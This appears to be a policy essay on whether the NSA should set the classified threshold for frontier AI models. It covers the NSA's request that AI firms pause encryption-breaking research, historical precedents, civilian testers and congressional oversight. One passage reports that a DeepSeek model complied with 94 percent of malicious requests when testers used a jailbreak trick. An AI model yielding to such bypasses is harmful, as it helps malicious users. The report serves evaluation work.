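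The formula also describes what a codebreaker gains. If the NSA breaks the encryption, it can read the traffic from the exposed period. The agency would want to break the old encryption early, have its rivals break it late, and have its foreign targets keep using it as long as possible. A pause would stop the companies from discovering and publishing attacks that the NSA might already be using, and a first look would give the agency new ones.

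The strongest evidence for the defensive reading is that the NSA has publicly urged people to replace the old encryption faster. On October 1 it announced measures to protect the government's classified and military systems from quantum computers. In December it called for an "immediate" acceleration, and VandeHei reported that this warning came sooner than even the companies had expected. An agency that cared only about reading messages would have kept quiet, because its foreign targets can follow the advice too, and the NSA loses access to the traffic of every target that does.

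The warning harmed the NSA less than it seems, though. Replacing encryption does not protect messages that someone has already recorded. American networks will probably switch before many foreign ones, which would leave the agency with targets for years. The companies' findings were also likely to leak or be rediscovered, so the NSA might have been giving up an advantage it expected to lose.

An agency might want outside research to pause either to protect attacks it already had or because it was worried about theft. An agency hoping for new attacks would want the work to continue in secret. According to Faisal's summary, the NSA asked the companies to confine any further research to a small team that coordinates with the agency. That would reduce the number of people who could leak a discovery and keep the NSA informed of new ones.

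The first look is harder to explain as defense. The NSA needs to hear about new attacks quickly because it sets the encryption standards for classified systems, but it doesn't need to hear before NIST, which sets them for everyone else. Reuters did not report any requirement for the agency to pass the findings on, and it is doubtful whether the NSA would submit a mathematical attack to the VEP.

The NSA is also considering limits on customers' use of commercial models to find weaknesses in encryption. Such limits would hinder criminals, but also independent researchers like the two who exposed the possible backdoor in Dual EC. If the NSA let only people it had cleared use the best models for this research, a similar weakness would be more likely to go unnoticed.

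On balance, the public evidence favours the defensive reading of the warning and the pause, but not of the first look. The agency's officials may also want different things. Wheatley quoted Soghoian as saying that with the NSA one never knows "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots".

The NSA's later conduct would help to settle whether it only wanted to buy time. If so, it should let the restrictions lapse once most organisations have replaced the old encryption. It should also let the companies attack the new post-quantum standards freely, because people need to know about any weakness before they depend on those standards. Anthropic and OpenAI made the same point in their statement, arguing that encryption earns trust "by surviving repeated attempts to break" it.

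### Whether the NSA already knew

Soghoian asks whether the NSA found the weaknesses first and kept them secret. If so, it could have warned people years ago, giving them time to replace the old encryption. A hurried replacement is expensive and can bring down important systems.

Some facts about the NSA give reason for suspicion. The agency claims to be the country's largest employer of mathematicians, and Soghoian notes that the public has seen no detailed account of an American codebreaking success since the Second World War. The NSA also knew about differential cryptanalysis long before academics published it. In 2015 it stopped approving P-256 for classified information but continued to approve a similar 384-bit curve, and some cryptographers wondered whether it had found a problem with P-256.

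None of this shows that the agency knew about these particular weaknesses. A longer key is an ordinary precaution, and the NSA had said it was preparing for quantum computers. It had also for years approved P-256 for protecting American secrets, which would have been reckless if it knew of a practical attack. The agency's mathematicians had far fewer academic competitors in the 1970s than they do now. The December 2 statement doesn't settle the question, because officials said only that the companies had "disclosed discoveries", without saying whether they were new to the government.

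Soghoian writes that only people with access to classified information could say whether the NSA knew, and the law forbids them to. If the agency said yes, foreign governments would learn that it could read some of their messages and would change their encryption. If it said no, they would learn the limits of its abilities, and might take a later refusal to answer as a yes. An agency that wants its silence to reveal nothing therefore has to stay silent even when the true answer would help its reputation.

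The government made an exception when it denied that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, but that denial revealed very little about the agency's mathematics.

Members of the congressional intelligence committees could still ask in private when the NSA first knew of each weakness, then compare that date with the date of the companies' reports. The public would have to trust the members' account, and the gap in the Senate's 1978 summary on DES is a reason for caution.

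### Objections to the proposed rules

Reuters' sources said that the NSA had shown its proposed rules to the AI companies. It is unclear whether the government would impose them formally or how widely they would apply. Industry leaders and independent experts objected almost at once, arguing that controls on research would themselves damage national security, according to Geller's *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (2026).

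Their most basic objection is that the rules wouldn't work. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian told Reuters. Foreign companies could continue research that American ones had stopped. One of the sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind. If both figures are right, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the American lead.

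But defenders who only want to buy time don't need a permanent monopoly. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their encryption in the first half of 2027, so even a six-month delay would cover much of that work, though many other organisations will take longer. A Chinese company with an equally good model would also have to choose the same problem and spend enough on it. However, the government made that choice easier by announcing that American models had found something. Rivals now know that the search is worth the money, and Valsorda's analysis suggests that the NSA's guidance offers a clue about where to look.

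Requiring clearances would cause trouble for foreign staff, because the United States normally gives clearances only to its citizens. The AI companies employ experts from around the world and would have to seek exemptions or restrict the research to Americans. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. They could then take their skills to a company in another country, which is the opposite of what the NSA wants.

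The government could reduce this harm by applying the rules only to practical attacks on encryption in current use. Most cryptographers could then continue their work, and the companies might need only a few cleared employees. But researchers often can't tell in advance whether an idea will lead to a practical attack, so a foreign mathematician might discover such an attack and then lose access.

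The legal basis is also uncertain. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat* (2026) reported that the NSA's authority to impose restrictions was unclear. Reuters couldn't determine which agency would enforce the rules, and noted that the Commerce Department has traditionally controlled encryption exports. Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA little support, because its section on covered models creates no power to license the models, let alone research done with them.

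A voluntary pause needs no such authority, because the companies can stop their own research. Altman evidently thinks they should defer to the government on this subject. But this answers the objection only if the companies are free to refuse the request, and the June export controls on Anthropic's models make that doubtful.

Free speech is a stronger objection to binding rules than to a request. American courts are very reluctant to let the government block publication in advance. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the export licensing rules for encryption software violated the First Amendment. Daniel Bernstein, the cryptographer who later sued NIST, had brought the case. The court withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before they did.

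The government can require silence from people who accept a clearance, and a company may decide what its products do for customers. But Democracy Now! reported that the NSA's plan would cut academic researchers off from AI tools for studying encryption. A professor who lost access because of a government order would have a better legal complaint than one who lost it because a company changed its terms. If the company acts on an unpublished request, the professor may never learn which happened.

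### What happened between 1977 and 1981

In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that published research on cryptography. Meyer warned that the society might break arms-export rules if it published papers on encryption or sent them abroad without a licence. He wrote as a private member of the society and didn't mention his employer. When journalists identified him, the NSA said he had acted on his own.

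The letter still worried universities. That October, Martin Hellman was due to attend a conference at Cornell University with two students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig. Stanford's lawyers were less sure they could protect the students than they were about protecting Hellman, so he presented the students' papers while Merkle and Pohlig stood beside him. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Ronald Rivest and his colleagues held back copies of their paper on the RSA encryption method for several months while lawyers considered the risk, then sent them out. Nobody was prosecuted. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that using the export rules to stop researchers from publishing their ideas would be unconstitutional.

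The government had a clearer power over patents. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets it order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order for a device that encrypted data. He could have gone to prison for discussing the work. The university's chancellor protested publicly, newspapers covered the story, and the government withdrew the order in June.

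After these defeats, the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, argued that some published research could harm national security and asked academics to discuss a compromise. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group, which in February 1981 recommended a voluntary trial. Researchers would send papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask them to change or withhold material. A panel that included outside experts could consider disputes, but the researchers would make the final decision. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

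Some researchers took part and others ignored the arrangement. The NSA objected to few papers, and the practice faded. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox, where Merkle then worked, not to publish a paper containing new ciphers. Someone leaked it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

Academic cryptography flourished, and banks and shops came to depend on it. The NSA may have lost a good deal of foreign intelligence as a result, but the public can't measure how much.

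The agency has a better defensive argument in 2026 than it had then. Rivest and Davida had designed ways to protect messages, so suppressing their work would have helped eavesdroppers and left Americans with weaker encryption. The AI companies have found ways to break encryption that people still use, and publishing the details now would put those people in danger.

The agency is also in a better position to get its way than it was in 1977. The university researchers it faced then needed only a pencil, paper and a postage stamp to publish, and their employers defended them in public. The best models now belong to a few companies that want government contracts and permission to export their products. The request to Anthropic reportedly took effect in October, but the public didn't hear about it until December.

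## Dividing the two jobs between agencies

In December 2013, six months after Snowden's first disclosures, a panel appointed by President Barack Obama proposed taking defensive work away from the NSA. A little over two years later, the agency instead brought its hackers and defenders closer together.

### The proposal of 2013 and the merger of 2016

The panel had five members, including a former acting head of the CIA and a former White House counter-terrorism chief. Their report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World*, argued that the NSA should do little besides foreign intelligence. It recommended making the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, a separate agency within the Defense Department, and having different people lead the NSA and Cyber Command.

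The panel worried that hackers who had found a way into a product would not want anyone to patch it. It also thought that managers notice successful spying more easily than successful defense, because spying produces intelligence for the president, while good defense leaves nothing to see. Companies and academics had told the panel that they no longer trusted the NSA's commitment to defense. This mattered because private companies run most of the networks that need protecting.

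The panel would have preferred to give the directorate to the Department of Homeland Security, but expected Congress to resist moving it out of the defense budget. It also accepted the best argument for a single agency, which is that people learn from doing both attack and defense. It said the two sides would have to keep working together after a split.

Obama didn't adopt the plan. Days before the report came out, the White House announced that it would keep the dual hat, because separate leaders would need elaborate procedures to coordinate and might duplicate each other's abilities.

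In February 2016 the NSA's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, merged the operational parts of the offensive and defensive directorates. Rogers complained that the agency had built "walls of granite" between the two, when both were often following the same foreign intruders. The Washington Post reported that the defensive side had about 3,000 people and the eavesdropping side about eight times as many. Some on the defensive side feared that companies would stop cooperating with them if they seemed to be part of the eavesdropping operation. Adam Schiff, then the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, supported the merger, arguing that a flaw that needs patching at home can often be used to collect intelligence abroad. Schiff, now a senator, has written a bill that would put AI regulation in the Commerce Department.

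The agency partly reversed the merger in October 2019, when Nakasone created a Cybersecurity Directorate and so gave defense its own chief again. The directorate's stated purposes were to combine intelligence and defense against foreign hackers and to share warnings more widely. Three months later, the directorate announced the Windows certificate flaw. This single case suggests that a public-facing defensive unit can win some arguments inside a spy agency. But the directorate's chief still reported to the same director as the agency's own hackers, so a similar arrangement today would not change who sets the AI threshold.

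### Britain, France and Germany

Britain created the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in 2016 by combining GCHQ's defensive arm with several smaller bodies, including a response team from the Cabinet Office. The merger moved civilian work into the spy agency so that it would be close to GCHQ's experts and secret information about attackers. The centre has its own chief executive and a London office where companies can meet its staff, but the chief executive reports to GCHQ's director.

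Britain gave AI testing to a civilian body, the AI Security Institute, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million, and it hired researchers from universities and AI companies. It still gets help from the intelligence agencies. GCHQ's director sat on the taskforce's advisory board, and the institute works with the NCSC on cyber risks. Because the institute tests models but doesn't license them or set a legal threshold, the British example shows that a civilian body can measure capabilities but doesn't show whether one can set the thresholds.

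France separates attack and defense more firmly. Its cyber defense agency, ANSSI, dates from 2009 and belongs to an office that serves the prime minister, while the foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, belongs to the armed forces ministry. In a 2018 review, the government defended the separation partly on the grounds that it made companies and citizens more willing to accept the state's help. ANSSI still depends on the intelligence services for information about attackers, and the same review set up a center where ANSSI shares information with them and the armed forces. People also move between the two sides. ANSSI's first head, Patrick Pailloux, left in 2014 to run the DGSE's technical directorate.

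Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI, began as the cipher office of the foreign intelligence service. In 1991 it became a separate agency under the interior ministry. But that ministry also oversees the federal police and the domestic intelligence service, which want to get into suspects' phones. In 2015 the news site Netzpolitik published documents showing that the BSI had helped with police spyware despite its public denials. Leaving the foreign intelligence service therefore reduced one conflict of interest but exposed the BSI to another, because it shares a minister with agencies that break into the phones it is supposed to secure.

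One way to compare these designs is to find the lowest official in charge of both the defenders and the hackers.

| Arrangement | Defensive or testing body | Lowest official over both sides |
|---|---|---|
| United States today | NSA's cybersecurity staff | Director of the NSA |
| The 2013 proposal | A new defense agency | Secretary of Defense |
| British cyber defense | NCSC | Director of GCHQ |
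| British AI testing | AI Security Institute | Prime minister |
| German cyber defense | BSI | Interior minister for police and domestic spies, chancellor for foreign spies |
| French cyber defense | ANSSI | Prime minister |
| A US regulator in the Commerce Department | New body | President |

A higher official has less of a personal stake in any one hacking operation. But prime ministers and presidents have little time for disputes about software, so the agencies settle most of them among themselves, and the agency that knows more has the advantage. There is no good evidence on which country's design leads to better decisions, because none of these countries publishes the flaws it keeps.

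### The break-up of the Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has split an agency with conflicting duties before. A 1954 law made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. In 1971 its new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry that the commission would be a referee and would not fight the industry's political battles. Critics were not satisfied, and at hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own experts questioned whether its emergency cooling rules would prevent a meltdown if a reactor lost its cooling water.

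Congress abolished the commission in October 1974. It gave safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and nuclear weapons to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. Both agencies opened in January 1975. The split took only three months because the old commission already had a regulatory staff that could move as a group.

Those people kept their old habits at the new agency. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. The NRC then tightened its rules so much that critics later called it too strict. In 2024 Congress told it to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear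 power.

The split also left the nuclear weapons plants, where the work was secret, outside the NRC's authority, and the Energy Department went on judging the safety of its own factories. After serious contamination at several of them, Congress created an outside safety board in 1988, but the board could only make recommendations. An AI law could leave a similar gap if it made a civilian body responsible for commercial models but exempted the versions that the NSA uses.

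The comparison is imperfect, because the NSA wants to use AI models, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission wanted an industry to grow. The Commerce Department is closer to the old commission, because its job is to promote American business. CAISI, the testing unit inside NIST, is meant to be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Commerce might therefore set a threshold too high, to spare companies a delay. That would still be an improvement in one way, because observers can guess the direction of a business department's bias, and Congress could correct for it, for example by writing a minimum standard into law. The NSA's bias is harder to predict and correct, because the agency has reasons to set a threshold too high and reasons to set it too low.

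### How the White House reined in the civilian testers

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Congress made up to $10 million available for it in 2024, far less than Britain had given its taskforce. The Trump administration renamed the institute in 2025 and told it to look for AI abilities that threaten national security. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies among those that would help the civilian unit develop and run tests.

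By June 2026 CAISI had testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that the order mostly extended this practice to more agencies. But Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) pointed out that the order gave CAISI no role of its own. CAISI can contribute only through the Commerce Department's right to be consulted on the benchmark and the framework.

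Within days of the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. One of these, published in September 2025, evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for bypassing safety training, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. A bank choosing a model could use that result. The report described the tests in general terms and revealed no secret hacking techniques.

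On June 26, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese systems (Office of Sen. Ted Budd, 2026). He asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside other agencies, including the NSA, and to publish its research "to the extent possible". The letter, copied to General Rudd, praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and did not ask the agency to give up its role.

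It doesn't seem to have worked. In November 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, described the unit as "tiny", with no permanent leader, and reported that it had stopped publishing its research. By then its official name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page, updated on September 30, listed all six of the unit's teams as not hiring, including the one that tests hacking ability.

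The White House was also taking more control. In October the administration planned to move three of the unit's senior officials there, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by The Information. They would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross, the two men Budd had written to. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By November, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the unit's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the unit formally belongs to NIST.

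A small testing unit may gain influence from working closely with the president's advisers, and companies may get quicker answers. But those advisers also want American AI companies to succeed and may not welcome an awkward test result. The NSA's hackers had no known part in silencing CAISI. So moving a decision out of an intelligence agency removes one source of pressure but may expose the official who takes over to another. The White House's AI policy has also moved closer to the intelligence agencies. Reuters reported that in October Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI czar. The NSA's director already answers to Clayton on intelligence matters.

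Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, has published both tests of individual models and general findings. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* said that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024, and that the institute had tested the first model able to complete some tasks that normally require an expert with ten years' experience. Readers learn how difficult the tasks are without seeing a usable exploit. But no statute protects the institute, so a minister could stop its reports much as the White House stopped CAISI's.

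Hickok (2026) argues in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the order should have built on CAISI's work and set up a public standard for evaluating AI. Hickok expects few foreign governments to trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. An international committee's rejection of the NSA ciphers Simon and Speck supports that prediction. Foreign buyers also have some reason to doubt a civilian American agency, but breaking into foreign networks isn't part of that agency's job.

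### Three bills for a regulator in the Commerce Department

Each of three proposals in Congress would create a civilian regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the proposals on December 4.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
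| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Standard for release | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval before release | Safety standards set by the government |
| Status in early December 2026 | Revised after its introduction in July | Introduced on December 3 | Discussion draft |

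The FRONTIER Act is the clearest about thresholds. A summary of the July version by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes thresholds based on computing power, revenue and spending. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise them after public comment, so anyone could see a change and object to it, which is impossible with the NSA's classified threshold. But these thresholds measure the size of a developer and its models rather than a model's hacking ability. If the Under Secretary could only raise them, the bill would also offer no quick way to cover a small company whose model turned out to be very good at hacking.

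Under the SAFE AI Act, models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve. Of the bills, this one goes furthest towards giving a civilian body the expertise and authority to judge models for itself. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three, but point out that most of it would not take effect for 18 months. Only the secretary's emergency power to halt a model would apply almost at once.

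The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The Act would give developers a legal decision they could contest, instead of informal pressure. It would also give the government much more power over developers than the executive order does.

The bills' sponsors are mainly worried about the companies. "No industry gets to police itself", Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Creating a Commerce regulator would not by itself cancel the NSA director's power under Executive Order 14409. Unless Congress or the president dealt with that power separately, a model might have to meet both a public standard at Commerce and a secret threshold at the NSA. The secret threshold could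 still affect who got the model early.

None of the three proposals is law, and the prospects for this year are poor. The FRONTIER Act began with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, July 2026). Obernolte, the leading Republican, has not formally joined the revised version. The SAFE AI draft has one Republican sponsor, Maloy. As of mid-September, none of the eleven bills covered in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) had reached the House floor. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to start again in the next one.

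Who should run the tests is also unsettled. Private testers can hire quickly and pay well, but unless the government assigns their work, they depend on the companies they assess to choose them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that there are only about five frontier developers, so government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new private industry. It also warned that a rule requiring CAISI's approval would be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. If CAISI's budget covered testing only one model a month and companies released three, it would have to approve some models without adequate testing or delay them.

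Housing the work in the Commerce Department is also a weakness, because the president can dismiss the Commerce Secretary, who would appoint the Under Secretary under the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that Congress should establish and fund an independent testing authority. One model is the NRC, which has five commissioners on fixed terms, with no more than three from the same party. Even that structure offers limited protection, since Trump dismissed one of the commissioners in 2025.

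### Whether civilians could do it without the NSA

The main objection to moving the threshold to a civilian body is that only the NSA has the hackers and secret knowledge to judge these models. A civilian body would certainly need the NSA's help, but the government has already tried sharing the work. A memorandum that Biden signed in October 2024 had the civilian institute run voluntary unclassified tests of new models, while the NSA developed classified tests of their hacking ability. A month later the institute began chairing a testing group that included the NSA, CISA and the Energy Department's national laboratories. The arrangement ended too soon to show whether it would have worked under pressure, but it shows that the NSA can supply classified tests without making the final decision.

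If the civilian official controls only the threshold, the NSA could still change which models get the label by making the test harder or easier. To detect this, the civilian body would need to see the scores and run old models on each new version of the test.

The NSA could also keep a test of its own. Suppose the threshold on both tests is 50, and a model scores 62 on the civilian test but 40 on the NSA's. If a model had to pass both tests to get the label, the NSA could keep one out of the review by making its own test harder. If passing either test were enough, this model would get the label regardless of its NSA score. The NSA could still bring in extra models by making its test too easy, but the civilian body could look at the scores and overrule it.

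The civilian body would need someone to explain what the classified scores mean, and the simplest solution is to borrow NSA staff for a year or two. They would know which techniques are new and which ones foreign hackers have used for years. But they would also expect to return to an agency that controls their promotions, so they might hesitate to rule against its interests. The civilian body could reduce this problem by recruiting some of its experts from the national laboratories, whose staff already hold clearances, and by leaving the final decision to people who won't be returning to the NSA.

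*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a broader arrangement in which NIST, the national laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would jointly set published hazard levels for AI. It models these on the government's categories for nuclear sites and dangerous germs. The NSA could contribute what it knows about attackers without choosing the levels alone. However, joint decisions are slow, and the proposal allows six months to publish the levels. Developers may release another generation of models in that time.

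The civilian body would also need to be able to tell when the NSA was leaving something out. NIST couldn't do that with Dual EC because it had no elliptic-curve expert of its own. CAISI is in a better position in principle, since its cyber team already tests how well models find flaws and build exploits. But a team that can't hire will struggle to keep up with models that improve every few months. CISA, the other obvious candidate, is short of staff too.

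Moving the decision to either of them now would probably replace a capable judge that has a conflict of interest with one that has to rely on what the NSA tells it for most things. The Atomic Energy Commission's regulators could change agencies in three months because they already existed. A civilian AI regulator would first need a law that stops the White House from silencing it, and money for its own hackers, staff with security clearances and secure computers.

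## Checks on an agency that keeps both jobs

Until Congress creates a civilian regulator with its own hackers, the NSA's director will probably keep setting the threshold. The order requires the director to consult other officials first, but all of them work for the president. Hickok complains that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. By contrast, when the government approves drugs or sets car safety rules, it publishes its criteria, invites comments and keeps records that a court can examine.

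Hickok describes the order correctly, but the existing oversight bodies can act without its authorization because their powers come from statutes and the Constitution, which an executive order can't override.

| Body | What it can see | What it can compel | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional intelligence committees | Classified documents and briefings | Testimony, documents, changes to budgets and laws | Repeated decisions that favour the agency's hackers |
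| NSA inspector general | Test records and messages inside the agency | Documents, but not a new decision | False records, misuse of a borrowed model |
| GAO | Treasury and CISA records, much less at the NSA | Very little at the NSA | A badly run test |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Classified counter-terrorism programmes | Nothing while it lacks a quorum | Nothing about the threshold |
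| Federal courts | Evidence that the parties bring | Binding orders | Open punishment of a developer |

### The committees that can see the secrets

The House and Senate intelligence committees have the broadest powers. The law requires spy agencies to keep them "fully and currently informed", and their members could ask for the benchmark, the threshold and every model's score. They also influence funding. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing funds, so Congress could attach conditions to the next budget.

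The committees can't ask about a change in the AI threshold unless they know it happened. The Pentagon already has to notify Congress within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation, and Congress could apply the same rule to any threshold change. The notice could stay classified to keep it from foreign spies.

Agencies don't always comply with such rules. Congress ordered the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon to set up a working group on the lessons of the war in Ukraine. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* records that the group did not exist and that the agencies had been "unresponsive to repeated congressional inquiries". In July 2026 the House committee complained that a "significant" amount of intelligence spending was missing from the budget documents it received, according to Federal News Network's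 *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026).

Senators can also question a nominee for director and vote against the appointment. Rudd had answered dozens of written questions before the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) held its hearing in January. But the hearing took place five months before Trump signed the order, so senators couldn't ask how Rudd would use the power it created. A single senator also has little leverage. Nextgov/FCW's *Senate confirms Josh Rudd to lead NSA and Cyber Command* (2026) reported that one senator put a hold on the nomination, but the Senate's leaders overcame it with a procedural vote of 68 to 28.

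The committees also want the NSA to have better AI. The House committee's bill would "significantly" increase funding for frontier models in "intelligence and cyber missions". It would also write the NSA's AI security centre into law and expand it, according to CyberScoop. Members who have voted to fund more models for the agency may not look closely at how it gets them.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes two relevant provisions in the Senate bill. One would require the Director of National Intelligence to tell the committees about any novel use of AI before the intelligence agencies deploy it. That might expose a plan to hack with a borrowed model, if officials regarded hacking with AI as novel. The other would have the NSA's director evaluate whether the VEP identifies AI flaws well enough.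 The director knows the process well, but also heads an agency that keeps flaws secret, and the VEP is the main restraint on that practice.

### Inspectors general and auditors

The NSA's inspector general can read the agency's internal records and interview its staff, and reports to Congress as well as to the director. The inspector general is therefore at least as well placed as any outside body to discover that a tester passed an exploit to the agency's hackers, or that someone backdated a document. But an inspector general can't change the threshold and usually takes months to finish a report.

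The post has also lacked a permanent holder. GAO's *Inspector General of the National Security Agency (NSA)*, an undated vacancy record, lists Kevin Gerrity as the acting official and a nomination awaiting Senate action. An acting inspector general has the same legal powers as a permanent one but may be more reluctant to challenge the director. The Pentagon's inspector general can also investigate the NSA, but the defense secretary may block an audit that involves intelligence and must then explain the decision to Congress.

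The intelligence agencies as a group have another inspector general, Christopher Fox, who wants the law enforcement powers that cabinet departments' inspectors already have. Federal News Network quoted him arguing that these powers could have exposed past intelligence abuses sooner. The House bill would grant him the powers. They would help him investigate the sale of a stolen model, but a director who sets a self-serving threshold probably hasn't committed a crime.

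A worried NSA tester can take a complaint to the intelligence committees, but needs to know how to do so without breaking secrecy rules. The Senate bill would give inspectors general seven days to provide that guidance. This matters because the testers may be the only people who see both a model's scores and the interest the agency's hackers have in it.

GAO has less power over the NSA than over other agencies. It can normally sue a department that withholds records, but the law bars it from suing over activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence. It has better access to the Treasury and CISA, which helped build the benchmark. An audit of both could show whether they tested the benchmark themselves or accepted the NSA's version.

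### A privacy board without a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has examined secret NSA programs and published its findings. In 2014 it concluded that the agency's mass collection of Americans' phone records had no adequate legal basis. On January 27, 2025, Trump fired its Democratic members, leaving one Republican on a five-seat board. The board now lacks a quorum, so it can't open investigations or issue reports, as Lawfare explained.

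Two of those members sued. A judge ruled the firings illegal, but in July 2025 an appeals court let them stand while the case continued (The Washington Times, 2025). In June 2026 the Supreme Court weakened the members' position by ruling that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, as Law360 reported in *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*. The case was still pending in November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to side with the board.

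Even a full board would help little here, because the law limits its reviews to counter-terrorism. The Supreme Court's decision matters more, since it weakens any new AI watchdog whose independence depends on fixed terms. Congress could compensate by having such a watchdog send its findings directly to the committees, so that firing its members wouldn't suppress a report they had already written.

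### What a developer can take to court

The order's closing provisions say it does not create "any right or benefit" that anyone can enforce against the government. Most executive orders include almost the same sentence. This provision would prevent a developer from suing if the director failed to consult CISA, or if the government kept a model for 45 days instead of 30.

Developers could still sue under other law. A developer that signed an agreement about how officials could use its model could sue for breach of contract. A developer could also argue that the government violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its opinions. According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge concluded that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power.

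That case concerned a public penalty that did obvious harm. A covered-model label would be harder to challenge in court. Courts normally review an agency's decision only if it has legal consequences, and the label by itself leads only to an invitation. The order also contains no standard that a judge could use to call a threshold too low. Wilson Sonsini (2026) expected the benchmark to operate as a classified intelligence function without public rulemaking, so there would be no record of comments and replies to review. A company that suspected the NSA of treating a rival more gently would need the rival's scores to prove it, and the government could try to keep those out of court as state secrets.

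If the label led to export controls, the developer would have a real injury to sue over. But Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review, so the developer would probably have to bring a constitutional claim.

Hickok also writes that nobody can get the benchmark's criteria or results through freedom of information requests. That is probably right about the benchmark, but the order does not suspend the freedom of information law. Protect Democracy's lawsuit forced the government to list 30 records it was withholding, and their dates showed that the system was already in use.

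### What the surveillance court shows about secret review

The United States already has judges who review intelligence work in secret. Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to approve wiretaps of suspected spies and terrorists on American soil. The government presents its case, and usually nobody argues against it.

Critics have long called the court a rubber stamp, and its approval record supports them or not depending on what one counts. The Department of Justice (2026) reported that in 2025 the government filed 254 final applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches. The court approved all 250 that sought electronic surveillance and changed only eight of them. But the government has to submit a draft at least seven days earlier, and it often rewrites or withdraws a draft after a judge raises concerns. The courts' own figures start from those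 drafts:

| Result in 2025 | Proposed applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Granted as proposed | 157 | 61% |
| Modified | 82 | 32% |
| Denied in part | 15 | 6% |
| Denied in full | 3 | 1% |
| Total | 257 | 100% |

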